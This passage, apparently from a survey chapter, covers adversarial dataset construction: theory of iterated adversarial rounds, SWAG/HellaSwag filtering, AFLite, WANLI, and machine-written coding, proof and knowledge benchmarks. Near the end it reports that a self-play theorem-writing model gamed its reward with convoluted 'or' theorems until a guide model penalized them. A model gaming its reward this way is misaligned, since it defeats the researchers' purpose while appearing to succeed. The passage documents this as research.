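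This design guarantees an error proportional to *ε*³ instead of *ε*², but with a large constant. The upper bound is 543*ε*³, which is lower than 11*ε*² only when *ε* is below about 2%. When *ε* is 1%, the bound falls from 0.11% to 0.054%. When *ε* is 5%, the bound is 6.8%, which is worse than ordinary data alone. The true error could be much lower than the bound, but the theory gives no reason to prefer the more elaborate design for a weak model.

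This design takes nine rounds instead of three, and another level would take 27. The rounds have to run one after another, because writers working separately might find the same weaknesses. All nine classifiers also have to be kept running so that they can vote. Shirali and colleagues doubt that deeper versions are practical.

### Whether the experiment contradicts the theory

Wallace and colleagues saw gains well after the third round. This does not contradict the theorem that progress can stall after three, because the proof shows only that a bad sequence of classifiers exists, not that real training will produce it. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* likewise summarizes the theorem as showing that progress "can stall after a few iterations". The 11*ε*² that three rounds guarantee is also 88 times the *ε*²/8 below which no guarantee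 is possible, and later rounds can make a lot of progress within that range.

The experiment's error rate stayed far above the theoretical floor. Its best RoBERTa model was wrong on 15.6% of the test items. If *ε* had been about that high, the floor would have been 0.3%, and the three-round guarantee would have been useless, since 11*ε*² is below *ε* only when *ε* is under about 9%. The comparison is rough, because *ε* refers to errors on the training mixture, and because Wallace and colleagues tested a single model trained on all the data rather than a vote among 20.

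Three of the theory's assumptions matter most here. First, it assumes that writers find all of a model's errors in every round. Real workers wrote 55 hypotheses per paragraph per round, so much of the progress over 20 rounds may have come from gradually finding weaknesses that the theory's writers would report immediately. Second, it assumes unlimited data, so it can't explain why ordinary examples are better when there are few examples and adversarial ones are better when there are many. Third, it holds *ε* fixed, so it doesn't account for better models. ALBERT's higher score on the same data suggests that RoBERTa's plateau was partly due to the model's own limitations. If a better model halves *ε*, both the three-round guarantee and the floor fall by three quarters.

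Shirali and colleagues tested for stalling in simulations without human writers. They used small photographs from CIFAR-10 and sentence pairs from SNLI, keeping only items that a small model had classified correctly so that a perfect score was possible. They then repeatedly trained new copies of the model, giving more weight to earlier errors. Across 100 runs on the images and 50 on the sentence pairs, the average error of the copies' majority vote leveled off above zero. Runs whose early classifiers shared errors in the way the proof describes tended to end with a higher error (correlations of 0.46 for images and 0.68 for sentence pairs). The majority vote's error at that early stage barely predicted its final error. The mechanism in the proof therefore seems to occur in real training, at least with very small models.

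So the theory and the experiment are compatible. The leveling-off that Wallace and colleagues saw near round 20 might be a stall of this kind, but it could equally reflect the limits of RoBERTa or of the writers. A machine writer could make further rounds cheap, as in reinforcement learning on tasks that models write and revise, but it could not remove the theoretical floor, which exists even with perfect writers.

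## Machines as filters and as writing assistants

Between 2018 and 2022, several teams split the work of building datasets between machines and people. In the earliest projects, the machine supplied wrong answers or chose which items to keep. In the latest, a language model wrote nearly all the text and people labeled it. These models were far weaker than current ones, so the results are better evidence of how to divide the work than of how well a machine can now do its share.

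### Swapping out the easy wrong answers

Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) built *SWAG*, a multiple-choice test about what happens next in a video. One item begins "On stage, a woman takes a seat at the piano. She", and the right ending is "nervously sets her fingers on the keys". The right ending is usually the video's real next caption, which a person wrote. Each item also needs three wrong endings. Because people leave annotation artifacts when they write wrong answers, the team used a language model to generate these endings, such as "sits on a bench as her sister plays with the doll".

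They chose among these endings by a procedure they called adversarial filtering:

1. The language model writes 1,023 different endings for each beginning, and the software takes nine of them as the current wrong answers.
2. The software splits the items at random and trains a classifier on 80% of them to tell real endings from generated ones.
3. In the other 20%, it finds wrong answers that the classifier rates below the real ending. It replaces two of these per item with unused endings that the classifier finds more convincing.
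4. It repeats the last two steps, with a new split and a newly trained classifier, until the classifier's accuracy stops falling.

The classifier combined four small models that used mainly stylistic features, such as an ending's length and word choice. Its accuracy fell from about 60% to nearly chance. The aim was to remove stylistic clues and leave endings that were wrong because they made no physical sense.

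Workers then verified the items. A worker saw the real ending mixed in with five generated ones, picked the best two and marked any gibberish. The real ending was in the top two for 73.7% of items, and those went into the dataset with that ending as the answer. After the first 1,000 items, the team used only one worker per item. The 113,000 questions cost $23,000, or about 20 cents each, a fifth of the estimated cost of an Adversarial NLI example. Five workers voting together scored 88%, and the best model scored 59.2%.

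### BERT overtakes the filter

That gap lasted two months. *BERT* (2018), the paper that introduced the model of the same name, reports that the model scored 86.3% on SWAG. The expert, one of SWAG's creators, had scored 85.0%, but the human scores are based on only 100 questions.

In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) investigated how BERT had done so well on SWAG. When they trained BERT on the endings alone, it still scored 74.8%. When they also shuffled the words in each ending, it scored 60.4%, still better than the best model in the original SWAG experiments. A model can hardly work out what happens next from a shuffled ending alone, so BERT had mostly learned to recognize machine-written text. SWAG's filter had removed only the traces of machine writing that its own small classifiers could detect.

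The procedure needed a better generator as well as a stronger filter. When the team reran it with BERT as the classifier, BERT's accuracy on the original generator's endings never fell below about 75%, because the pool contained too few endings that BERT would misclassify as human-written. When GPT, a better language model, generated the endings, BERT's accuracy dropped below 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

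For their new dataset, HellaSwag, Zellers and colleagues therefore used GPT to write endings and the larger version of BERT to filter them. They also added passages from WikiHow, a site of how-to articles. The harder filtering made human verification more important. On the video captions, people at first scored only 60%. Workers flagged generated endings that seemed realistic, the software replaced them, and after several rounds human accuracy reached 94%. On WikiHow, where endings were two sentences long, giving GPT more room for mistakes, people scored 93.5% from the start. On the finished test of 10,000 questions, people scored 95.6% and the large BERT 47.3%.

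The large BERT was the best of the models tested, even though it had done the filtering. This doesn't contradict the penalty Phang and colleagues found for copies of the filter, because the other models here were mostly weaker to begin with. The filter's strength also mattered. In a separate test on the WikiHow items, the large BERT scored about 41% when it had done the filtering itself, but 63% when the filter was a version of BERT a third of its size.

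Zellers and colleagues point out that adversarial filtering works only in a middle range, where the generator makes mistakes that people notice but the filter fails to detect. Better generators make that range harder to find. A current model asked to continue a WikiHow passage would usually write something sensible, which is useless as a wrong answer. It would have to be told to write wrong endings, and verifiers would have to judge subtler errors.

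### Filtering what people have already written

Adversarial filtering needs a large pool of generated alternatives and a new classifier in every pass, which takes a lot of computation when the classifier is BERT. To avoid both requirements, *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced AFLite, which Phang and colleagues later adapted for their comparison of 18 models. The WinoGrande team trained RoBERTa only once, on 6,000 of their 53,000 commonsense problems, and then discarded those 6,000. After that, they had to retrain only the simple classifiers used to choose which items to remove.

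Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, gave AFLite a formal goal. It should find, among all subsets with at least *n* items, the one on which simple classifiers are least accurate when trained on one part of the subset and tested on the rest. There are far too many subsets to try, so AFLite approximates the ideal subset by repeatedly deleting the items that those classifiers most often get right.

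Le Bras and colleagues' filter cut the SNLI training set from 550,000 pairs to 92,000. RoBERTa scored 92.6% on the original data and 62.6% when trained and tested on the filtered data. The smaller training set explains little of the drop, since a random 92,000 pairs gave 88.3%. A version of RoBERTa that saw only the hypothesis fell from 72.0% to 48.5%, so the filter removed many of the artifacts without anyone having to identify them.

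Human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%. The researchers calculated these figures from the five labels SNLI already had for each pair, so the drop means annotators disagreed on a larger share of the pairs the filter kept. The researchers acknowledge that the filter may also delete items that are easy for legitimate reasons.

RoBERTa trained on a milder version of the filtered set, with 182,000 pairs or a third of SNLI, roughly matched or beat its results from the full dataset on most outside tests. The largest gains were on HANS, the word-overlap test, where accuracy on one type of sentence rose from 28.2% to 46.3%. Kaushik and colleagues, by contrast, found that training only on questions that fooled a model made models perform worse on other tests. AFLite is less drastic because it removes items that simple classifiers can reliably predict and keeps many that a full model gets right.

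AFLite only selects from items that people have already written and labeled. It therefore adds very little to the cost of a dataset, but it can't expose a weakness that none of the original writers happened to test.

### Copying the style of adversarial questions

In *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) had a machine write whole training questions. They started from the 30,000 human-written training questions in *Beat the AI* and tried to produce many more like them.

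One example uses a Wikipedia passage about the actors who played the Master in *Doctor Who*. Software trained on phrases that human writers had highlighted first marked "Derek Jacobi" as a likely answer. BART, a text-generating model, then wrote a question for that answer. When trained on ordinary SQuAD questions, BART generated "Who portrayed the Master in the 2007 episode 'Utopia'?" When trained on the adversarial questions, it produced "Who played the Master first, Derek Jacobi or John Simm?", which requires a comparison.

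The harder style led to more mistakes. For example, after training only on the questions written against BiDAF, BART generated a question about who replaced John Simm as the Tenth Doctor, but Simm played the Master. The team checked 30 questions from each version of BART by hand. They found 77% valid when it had trained on all the adversarial questions and 93% when it had also trained on 10,000 SQuAD questions, so they used the mixed training data.

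Models also checked the questions. Six copies of a question-answering model, trained with different random seeds, answered each one. If at least five gave the intended answer, the software kept the intended answer. Otherwise, if at least two agreed on an answer, the software recorded that one, and if no two agreed, it discarded the question. This rule favors questions that models can answer, and nothing in the process required a question to fool a model, so the questions were adversarial only in style.

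For the main test, the team put four versions of RoBERTa on Dynabench and randomly assigned each crowdworker one to try to fool. Workers earned 20 cents a question and another 50 cents for each confirmed model error, and an expert checked every apparent success.

| Training data | Validated error rate against live writers | F1 on *Beat the AI* questions written against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 20.7% | 26.4 |
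| SQuAD and *Beat the AI* | 17.6% | 53.1 |
| The same, plus 314,811 synthetic questions | 8.8% | 58.0 |
| The same, plus 1.5 million more synthetic questions | 12.3% | 57.8 |

The synthetic questions halved the rate at which people could fool the model but raised its score on the fixed test only slightly. Adding the human adversarial questions doubled that score but made the model only slightly harder to fool. A fixed adversarial test is evidently a poor guide to how often new writers will fool a model. The extra 1.5 million questions brought no further improvement on either measure.

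Synthetic data alone didn't match human data on the hardest questions. In an earlier experiment, a model trained only on the best synthetic set scored about the same on SQuAD as one trained on the human questions (87.0 F1 to 86.9), but lower on the questions written against RoBERTa (45.9 to 54.2). BART had learned to write the synthetic questions from the human ones, so people still had to find the models' weaknesses before a machine could produce more questions of the same kind.

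The method also worked with ELECTRA, the later model that Kaushik and colleagues had used as a target. On the Dynabench leaderboard that Thrush and colleagues published in 2022, an ELECTRA model trained with the synthetic questions ranked first in question answering, with an F1 of 82.66, more than six points ahead of the runner-up.

### Suggesting questions to a human writer

A model that is hard to fool makes the next round slower. In *Models in the Loop* (Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues, 2021), unaided writers fooled the synthetically trained ELECTRA with only 1.86% of their questions. At that rate, each confirmed error took about 81 minutes of writing. The comparable time in the hardest round of Adversarial NLI, a different task, was under six minutes.

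The team gave writers a "generative annotation assistant", a version of BART that suggested questions. The writer highlighted an answer in the passage, pressed a button, and could then accept the suggestion, edit it, ignore it or ask for another. In some settings the assistant also proposed the answer. It offered either the questions to which BART gave the highest probability, those on which the target model was least confident, or those that the target model got most wrong. Some questions in the last group were bad, but the team hoped they would still give the writer a useful start.

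They compared 20 settings and collected 2,000 valid questions in each. Three other workers checked every question. The table shows six of the settings.

| Writer's task | What the assistant suggests | Seconds per question (median) | Validated error rate | Minutes per confirmed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write ordinary questions | Nothing | 57.2 | 0.63% | 192 |
| Write ordinary questions | Questions the target gets wrong | 55.6 | 4.02% | 29 |
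| Fool the target | Nothing | 61.5 | 1.86% | 81 |
| Fool the target | Questions the target gets wrong | 63.9 | 6.30% | 21 |
| Fool the target | Answers with likely questions | 38.5 | 5.63% | 16 |
| Fool the target | Answers with questions the target gets wrong | 44.2 | 9.46% | 11 |

Bartolo and colleagues report a 37.4% gain in speed and a fivefold increase in the error rate. Those figures come from different settings, but the setting in the last row comes close to both. Its workers were 28% faster than unaided adversarial writers, fooled the target model five times as often, and needed about a seventh of the time for each confirmed error.

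The workers in the second row had no instruction to fool a model and never saw its answers, yet they produced twice as many confirmed errors as the unaided adversarial writers. Choosing good suggestions raised the error rate more than live feedback and a bonus did.

A higher error rate did not always mean better training data. Training on the questions in that second row gave an F1 of 26.1 on the *Beat the AI* questions written against BERT, compared with 34.2 for questions from unaided adversarial writers. Questions written with the best assistant raised the score to 40.3. But on the 12 competition datasets that Kaushik and colleagues also used, none of the 15 settings that combined adversarial writing with an assistant matched unaided adversarial writing. The suggestions seem to have pushed writers toward the kinds of question the assistant had learned, which helped on similar tests and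 hurt slightly on different ones. With only 2,000 questions per setting, small differences may also be due to chance.

The assistant mainly helped workers find ideas. They requested fewer than one suggestion per question on average, so they must have written many questions without help. They also made the final decision on every question and answer, and other people did all the verification.

### A machine writes and people label

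In *WANLI*, Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) noticed that crowdworkers are good at judging sentences but tend to repeat themselves when writing them. They therefore used GPT-3 for nearly all of the writing of NLI examples and asked people to label the results.

The team started with a RoBERTa model trained on MultiNLI and looked for examples on which the model's confidence in the right label had changed most during training. For each one, they found four others with the same label that the model represented in a similar way, and these usually needed similar reasoning. They then gave all five to GPT-3 as a prompt for writing more. One of the originals pairs "5 percent probability that each part will be defect free" with a 95 percent chance of a defect. GPT-3 produced "1 percent of the seats were vacant" and "99 percent of the seats were occupied", which applies the same reasoning to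 a new situation.

The software then kept the half of the new examples on which RoBERTa had wavered most. If *pₑ*(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model gave label *y* to example *x* after pass *e* through its training data, the measure is

max over *y* of the standard deviation of *pₑ*(*y*|*x*) across all passes *e*.

This calculation doesn't depend on an example's correct label, and people labeled the examples only after the filtering. A labeling mistake therefore could not help an example get selected, although it can in ordinary adversarial collection.

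Two crowdworkers reviewed each of 118,724 examples, and either could label, revise or discard it. The final dataset has 107,885 examples, of which only 3.54% contain a human revision. The team discouraged heavy editing because workers who rewrote freely in pilot studies reintroduced the familiar artifacts of NLI data.

RoBERTa did better on all eight outside tests after training on WANLI than after training on MultiNLI, which is four times as large. Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 89.3% on HANS and from 32.4% to 41.1% on Adversarial NLI. Adding MultiNLI to WANLI worsened the results on seven of the eight tests.

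WANLI also compares well with human-written adversarial data. A model trained on WANLI scored 89.3% on HANS and 72.7% on GLUE's expert-written diagnostic set, while one trained only on Adversarial NLI scored 80.6% and 65.7%. On Adversarial NLI's own test set, however, the model trained on WANLI scored 41.1% and the one trained on Adversarial NLI scored 55.2%. Liu and colleagues could not afford to test the parts of their process separately, so the gains may come as much from how they chose examples for GPT-3 to imitate as from what GPT-3 wrote.

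GPT-3 was markedly weak at writing contradictions. Liu and colleagues gave it equal numbers of examples with each label, but reviewers labeled only 15% of the final dataset as contradictions. The team suggests that a model trained mostly on coherent text has difficulty writing two sentences that conflict. Many of the intended labels were wrong, so human labeling was essential with this model.

GPT-3 also left artifacts of its own. A classifier that saw only the hypothesis scored 41.6% on WANLI. That is above the 33% expected from guessing but below the 49.6% on an equally large sample of MultiNLI, so WANLI's hypotheses contain weaker clues to the label. But a classifier that saw only the premise scored 42.9% on WANLI. In MultiNLI the premise contains no clues, because workers wrote one hypothesis per label for each premise, whereas GPT-3 wrote both sentences and so left clues in both.

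Human reviewers did not always agree on a label. One premise says that violent crime in the United States has dropped by "almost half" since 1991, and the hypothesis is that it has not dropped by half. One reviewer chose entailment and the other chose contradiction. When two reviewers disagreed, the team picked one of their labels at random. That may do little harm in a large training set, but the team used the same rule for the 5,000 test examples, so some of the official answers were chosen at random.

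## Machine-written rounds when code can check the answer

People had to label WANLI's examples because no program can decide whether one sentence entails another. Solutions to contest programming problems are easier to check. A computer runs the submitted program on hidden test inputs, and the program passes if every output is correct. The expected outputs come from another program, called the reference solution. A language model that could write the problem, the reference solution and the tests might therefore do all three jobs that people did on Dynabench.

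### Models as problem setters

In *AutoCode*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a random problem from the contest site Codeforces and asked it to make a new one by adding, removing or changing conditions. The model also wrote an efficient reference solution and a brute-force one. Brute-force programs typically try every possibility, so they are too slow for large inputs but simple enough that they are rarely wrong. The software ran both solutions on many inputs and kept the problem only if their outputs matched on every input the brute-force solution finished.

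This check discarded 27% of the problems and raised the share with a correct reference solution from 86% to 94%. Those figures imply it caught about two-thirds of the wrong solutions and threw out about a fifth of the right ones. The remaining 6% error rate may be tolerable in training data, but it is high for adversarial collection. By the formula given earlier, keeping only the problems that an 80% accurate model fails would raise the share of wrong keys to 24%, or to 56% with a 95% accurate model.

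The tests can be wrong too. Zhou and colleagues ran almost 200,000 human submissions, half of them correct, through four existing collections of tests. The collections rejected between 26% and 46% of the correct programs, often because the test inputs broke the problem's rules. An adversarial procedure would count each of those rejections as a model error. AutoCode reduces these wrongful rejections with a validator, a program that throws out illegal inputs. The model writes three validators, and the software keeps the one that does best on 40 sample inputs, 30 of which are almost legal. AutoCode's tests rejected 14.1% of the correct programs in the same comparison, and only 1.2% in a later trial with a newer model and 720 recent problems.

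Expert contest programmers rated 3.2% of AutoCode's problems good enough for the top international contests. They also found that the model mostly combined known algorithms and rarely invented a new kind of problem. OpenAI's o3 also rated the problems' quality, but its ratings barely correlated with the experts' (0.07), although the experts agreed well with one another (0.71). Zhou and colleagues concluded that the system still needs people to pick the good problems. Newer models may be better judges than o3, which dates from 2025.

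### Changing the solution first

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BenchEvolver*, made the reference solution the starting point. They worked mainly with LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems on which leading models now average more than 90%. Each original problem is called a seed, and the procedure goes as follows:

1. A language model, the writer, changes the seed's reference solution so that it needs a new algorithmic idea and the old method no longer works.
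2. The writer composes a problem statement that describes what the new program computes, and then a second program that generates test inputs. Running the new solution on those inputs gives the expected outputs.
3. A model that sees only the statement writes a brute-force solver. Separately, a model works out the outputs for the sample inputs from the statement, without using either program. If the three sets of sample outputs disagree, the system tries to repair whichever part seems to be at fault, and discards the problem after three failed repairs. It also runs the brute-force solver on the hidden tests that are small enough.
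4. Each target model makes four attempts. The software accepts the problem if it is at least one difficulty level above the seed and no easier than the version it was made from. A model acting as judge can still reject it as a near copy, or because its difficulty comes from vague wording or odd edge cases.
5. The system stores the result in memory, including the reason for any rejection and the mistakes the target models made, and shows this record to the writer before the next attempt. A shared memory lists the ideas that have worked for other seeds. A problem that reuses one of them must be harder than usual to be accepted.

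An accepted problem becomes the starting point for the next change. By default, each seed gets at most ten attempts and three accepted problems.

Starting from a working program and then writing the problem statement helps prevent wrong answer keys, because the program already supplies the answers. A model that writes the statement first must then solve its own problem to produce the key, and it is more likely to get the key wrong when the problem is hard.

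The statement can still be wrong. It might omit a rule that the program follows, or describe the intended behavior of a program that has a bug. The brute-force solver should expose many of these mismatches, because the model that writes it never sees the reference solution. It can't expose a misreading that both programs share, or an error that appears only on inputs too large for it to finish.

Wu and colleagues also applied the method to SciCode, a set of scientific programming tasks where brute force is rarely possible. Instead, a model tries three times to solve the task from the statement alone, and its best attempt must pass at least half the tests. This can reveal that a statement omits something important, but it is a much weaker check on the answer than brute force.

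### From sums to binary digits

One seed, "Copy Arrays", gives a list of numbers with a lower and an upper bound for each position. The task is to count the lists that stay within the bounds and have the same differences between neighbors as the original. Any such list is the original with a number *d* added to every entry. If the original is 1, 2, 3, 4 and the bounds are 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–5, then *d* can be 0 or 1 and the answer is 2. A program only has to find the range of *d* that each position allows and count the values that all the ranges share.

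The writer replaced the differences with XOR, which compares two numbers in binary and gives a 1 wherever their digits differ. The first number of the new list, *x*, still determines all the others, but the values of *x* that a position allows may now have gaps between them. With the same list and bounds, the third position requires *x* XOR 2 to be 3 or 4, so *x* must be 1 or 6. Only *x* = 1 satisfies all four positions, so the answer is 1.

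A brute-force solver can try every *x* when the numbers are small. In the full problem, *x* can be up to a billion and the list can have 100,000 entries, so an efficient solution has to work with the binary digits. On their project page, Wu and colleagues report that models solved the seed problem in all eight attempts and the new problem in four of eight.

Some seed problems changed more than once. One involved finding the largest number that appears only once in a list. The first new version requires doing this for many different stretches of the list, and the second for paths through a tree.

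### Yield, validity and variety

To test the order of the steps, Wu and colleagues ran three versions of the system on the same 65 seeds, with GPT-5.4-mini as the writer.

| Version | Seeds that gave at least one accepted problem | Accepted problems judged valid |
|---|---|---|
| Statement first | 29 (45%) | 79.3% |
| Solution first, without memory | 37 (57%) | 86.2% |
| Full BenchEvolver | 45 (69%) | 97.7% |

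The 97.7% rate is a strong result because these rates cover only problems that had passed the difficulty filter, where bad answer keys tend to be more common. But the judge was another model, Claude Opus 4.7, which may have missed subtle errors. It would probably have missed them in all three versions, so the comparison is more reliable than any single rate. Both memory and the order of the steps evidently matter. With other writers, the full system's validity ranged from 89.9% to 96.7%.

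Six expert contest programmers judged the problems' variety and difficulty. They reviewed 207 machine-written problems and 72 seeds without being told which were which. Their median difficulty estimate on the Codeforces scale was 1125 for the seeds, roughly beginner level, and 2100 for the new problems, roughly strong amateur level. They also rated the new problems more novel than the seeds (3.10 out of 5, compared with 2.21) and slightly clearer (4.83, compared with 4.45).

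The experts listed the algorithms each problem needed, and the number of categories rose from 19 among the seeds to 30 among the new problems. Some increase was likely because there were almost three times as many new problems as seeds. Better evidence is that in 95.6% of the families they reviewed, each made up of a seed and its descendants, at least one descendant needed a category that the seed didn't. The writer was therefore doing more than changing the story or adding conditions.

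### How much harder the problems are

Wu and colleagues then used the method to build a new benchmark, LiveCodeBench-Plus. Gemini-3.1-Pro wrote the problems in the hard section, and the target models were GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.1-Pro. The eight models tested averaged 87.0% on the 43 seeds and 45.7% on the 55 problems made from them.

| Model | Role in the hard section | Seeds | New problems | Drop in points |
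|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Target | 94.8% | 49.7% | 45.1 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | Target and writer | 96.5% | 56.8% | 39.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | None | 97.1% | 62.3% | 34.8 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | None | 87.8% | 50.5% | 37.3 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | None | 82.0% | 43.2% | 38.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | None | 79.7% | 21.7% | 58.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | None | 83.7% | 23.2% | 60.5 |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | None | 74.4% | 58.6% | 15.8 |

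Selection exaggerates the drop for the two targets, because the team chose seeds that the targets already solved reliably and kept new problems because the targets failed them. With only eight attempts per problem, some new problems will also have looked hard because the models were unlucky.

Most of the added difficulty is real, since the models outside the loop lost almost as many points on average as the two targets (40.9, compared with 42.4), and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost more than either target. But the choice of targets probably affected the ranking. Qwen-3.7-Max scored lowest of the eight models on the seeds and second highest on the new problems, ahead of both targets. GPT-5.5 was about as good as the targets on the seeds but lost five to ten points less. It may be the better programmer, or it may have avoided a penalty by not being a target. The models also ran with different reasoning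 settings and a ten-minute limit per request, so some of the differences may reflect speed.

Gemini-3.1-Pro failed many of the problems it had written, and Wu and colleagues treat this as evidence that the method doesn't depend on a stronger model teaching weaker ones. The selection process partly produced this result, because the software kept only problems that the target models often failed, and Gemini-3.1-Pro was one of the targets. The result still shows that a model can write a sound problem and key and then fail to solve the problem from its statement. The likely reason is that writing a problem is easier than solving it, since the writer chooses the idea in advance and can repair its mistakes, whereas the solver has to discover the idea.

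Zhou and colleagues found a different kind of problem that a model couldn't solve. In about 4.2% of AutoCode's cases, the model wrote a solvable problem but its own reference solution was wrong. AutoCode's checks discard these problems because finding them requires human experts. Starting from the solution doesn't recover them either, since the model then needs a working solution before it writes the problem. Automatic checking therefore limits machine-written problems to those the model can solve at least once when it has the advantage of choosing the idea.

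### Where people remained

LiveCodeBench-Plus relied on people to write all the seeds and to check every machine-written problem for correctness and meaning. The system produced 90 problems (55 hard and 35 medium), of which 64 entered the benchmark. The other 26 failed a quality standard based on programming olympiads or fell outside the required range of difficulty. Wu and colleagues don't report how many were rejected for each reason, so it is hard to tell how much the human reviewers improved the set.

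The other 27 of the benchmark's 91 problems are difficult originals from LiveCodeBench, so people wrote almost 30% of it. The team also kept a machine-written problem only if the eight models' combined pass rate on it was between 5% and 75%, and applied the same upper limit to the originals. The eight models' results therefore affected which problems were in the final test, on which the models scored between 27.5% and 62.6%. A model released later gives a fairer idea of how hard the test is.

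### Training on the new problems

In a separate experiment, Wu and colleagues used gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, as both writer and target. They started with 880 older LiveCodeBench problems and selected those the model solved in all five attempts. The model turned 404 of these into 586 harder problems that it could still sometimes solve. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning, rewarding programs that passed every test, and compared three sets of training problems.

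| Training problems | LiveCodeBench hard (80 problems) | LiveCodeBench-Pro easy (96) | New medium problems by Gemini-3-Flash (35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 40.0% | 64.6% | 30.5% |
| 880 seeds | 45.1% | 70.8% | 33.7% |
| 586 machine-written | 47.6% | 71.8% | 38.2% |
| Both | 48.7% | 72.9% | 37.3% |

The machine-written problems were better training data than the seeds on all three tests, even though there were fewer of them. But the differences are small. On the two public tests, training on both sets instead of the seeds alone gained about three problems on one and two on the other. Each figure is also the best score reached during training, which inflates all the results, and is averaged over only two runs.

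The seeds were a weak comparison because the model already solved many of them every time, and a problem it always solves teaches it little. A comparison with equally hard human-written problems would show whether the machine's problems are as good as people's. Still, training only on its own harder problems did not make the model worse on the ordinary tests, unlike the training Kaushik and colleagues studied, which used questions that had fooled a model. The tests were also contest problems, so the experiment did not measure the effect on other kinds of programming.

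### Difficulty of the wrong kind

A program can confirm an answer without showing that the problem tests the intended skill. In *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?*, Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) kept the solution fixed and let a model rewrite only the statement until four target models failed. Accuracy fell from 86.0% to 56.4% on problems with fast algorithms, and from 61.4% to 41.9% on problems with no known fast algorithm. Wording alone can therefore make a problem much harder for a model. Some of BenchEvolver's effect could also come from unfamiliar wording, although the experts' clarity ratings and the new algorithms suggest that this is not the main cause.

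Human annotators reviewed a sample of 480 rewritten statements and found that 20 (4.2%) had changed the task or introduced an error, despite the automatic checks. The team removed those 20. At the same rate, about 70 more would remain among the statements that nobody reviewed.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MetaBench-Harness*, gave the machine more freedom by letting a model rewrite the software that generates the problems. One contest problem about constructing a list of numbers became a task of finding an input that tricks a faulty checking program. The new task is a reasonable test of code auditing but no longer measures the original skill. A stronger model judged that only 70% of the final round's programming problems were valid, measured the intended ability and had a reliable checker. Human reviewers agreed with that model just 68% of the time on whether a task measured the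 intended ability, the hardest of these three criteria to check automatically.

### Proof agents and a problem set that hardens

Mathematical proofs written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, avoid the problem of wrong answer keys. If the proof passes, the theorem as written is true. In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) built an agent that rewrites its own prompts, tools and methods for proving theorems but can't change the software that checks its proofs.

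The agent trains on a set of 76 problems that gets harder as the agent improves. After each generation, if the best agent solves more than 30% of the set, the software retires up to six problems that every agent in that generation solved. Each replacement comes from the next difficulty level if the best agent has solved at least 70% of the current level, and from the current level otherwise. To keep scores comparable, the team reruns the best agent on the new set. If its score falls from 39% to 32%, the new set counts as 1.22 times as hard. After 15 generations, the set was 3.17 times as hard as at the start.

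Li and colleagues tested agents on 244 problems not used in training. The first agent solved 12.7%. The best agent from the run with a changing set solved 45.1%, compared with 32.0% for the best agent from a run with a fixed set.

The evidence that the changing set caused this difference is weak. The team did only one run of each kind, and tested nine agents from the changing run but only two from the fixed one. A second-generation agent from the changing run already solved 38.9%, when the set was only 1.11 times as hard as at the start. Most of the improvement therefore came before the problems got much harder, and luck in the agents' early rewrites could explain the advantage over the fixed run. A ninth-generation agent from the changing run solved only 11.9%.

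The agents also wrote none of the problems. The study used fixed rules to automatically choose each round's problems from a pool of 365 written by people. The pool consisted of simple exercises by the researchers and problems from two existing benchmarks.

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes new theorems as it tries to prove 3,323 target theorems. For each target it hasn't proved, one copy of a model, the writer, produces a simpler related theorem, and another copy, the solver, tries to prove both. The writer's reward is higher when the solver succeeds only occasionally. A third copy, the guide, scores each new theorem for relevance and clarity.

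Without the guide, the writer learned to earn its reward with long, convoluted theorems, and over 80% of them eventually had conclusions that joined alternatives with "or". Lean could still check every proof, but the theorems no longer helped the solver prove its targets. With the guide, the 7-billion-parameter model proved more of the targets after 200 rounds than a 671-billion-parameter model did in four attempts at each. However, people had shaped the guide's standards. During a long trial run, Bailey and colleagues read the generated theorems for flaws and revised the guide's instructions to penalize those flaws.

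## Machine-written rounds when no program can check the answer

No program can confirm the recorded answer to a question about history or a medical scan. A model that writes such questions from memory may get the answers wrong, and it tends to produce questions that other models can also answer. Researchers have tried giving the question-writing model a document or tool that the solving model lacks, and having it build the data so that the answer is set in advance. They have also used panels of model judges in place of human verifiers.

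### Writing from a document the solver can't see

Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2024), in *AutoBencher*, gave GPT-4 Turbo Wikipedia articles and had it write questions and answers from them. The models being tested had to answer without the articles. For math, GPT-4 Turbo wrote Python code to calculate each answer, and the tested models had to answer without Python. For other languages, it wrote the questions in English and a model translated them.

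The system searches for hard topics instead of hard questions. GPT-4 Turbo proposes five topics, such as "important events in World War II", and the software drops any whose Wikipedia article has had fewer than 500,000 views. GPT-4 Turbo writes 50 questions on each remaining topic, and a weaker model, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, answers them. GPT-4 Turbo then sees the accuracy on each topic and proposes five more that should be harder. After eight of these rounds, the software gives each topic *c* a score:

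*J*(*c*) = novelty + difficulty + 10 × separability.

All three terms come from the results of 17 models. Difficulty is the error rate of the best model. Separability is the average distance of the models' accuracies from their mean, and it has a weight of 10 because it is usually small. Novelty is 1 minus the rank correlation between the models' actual accuracies and those predicted from their results on older benchmarks, so a topic on which a normally strong model does badly scores high on novelty. Finally, GPT-4 Turbo writes several hundred new questions on the winning topic. A run costs about $15.

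| Subject | Best model's error rate, human-written tests | Best model's error rate, AutoBencher |
|---|---|---|
| History | 10.3% | 44.0% |
| Economics | 5.6% | 32.1% |
| Science | 40.0% | 47.5% |
| Math | 38.6% | 51.4% |
| Other languages | 60.6% | 11.3% |

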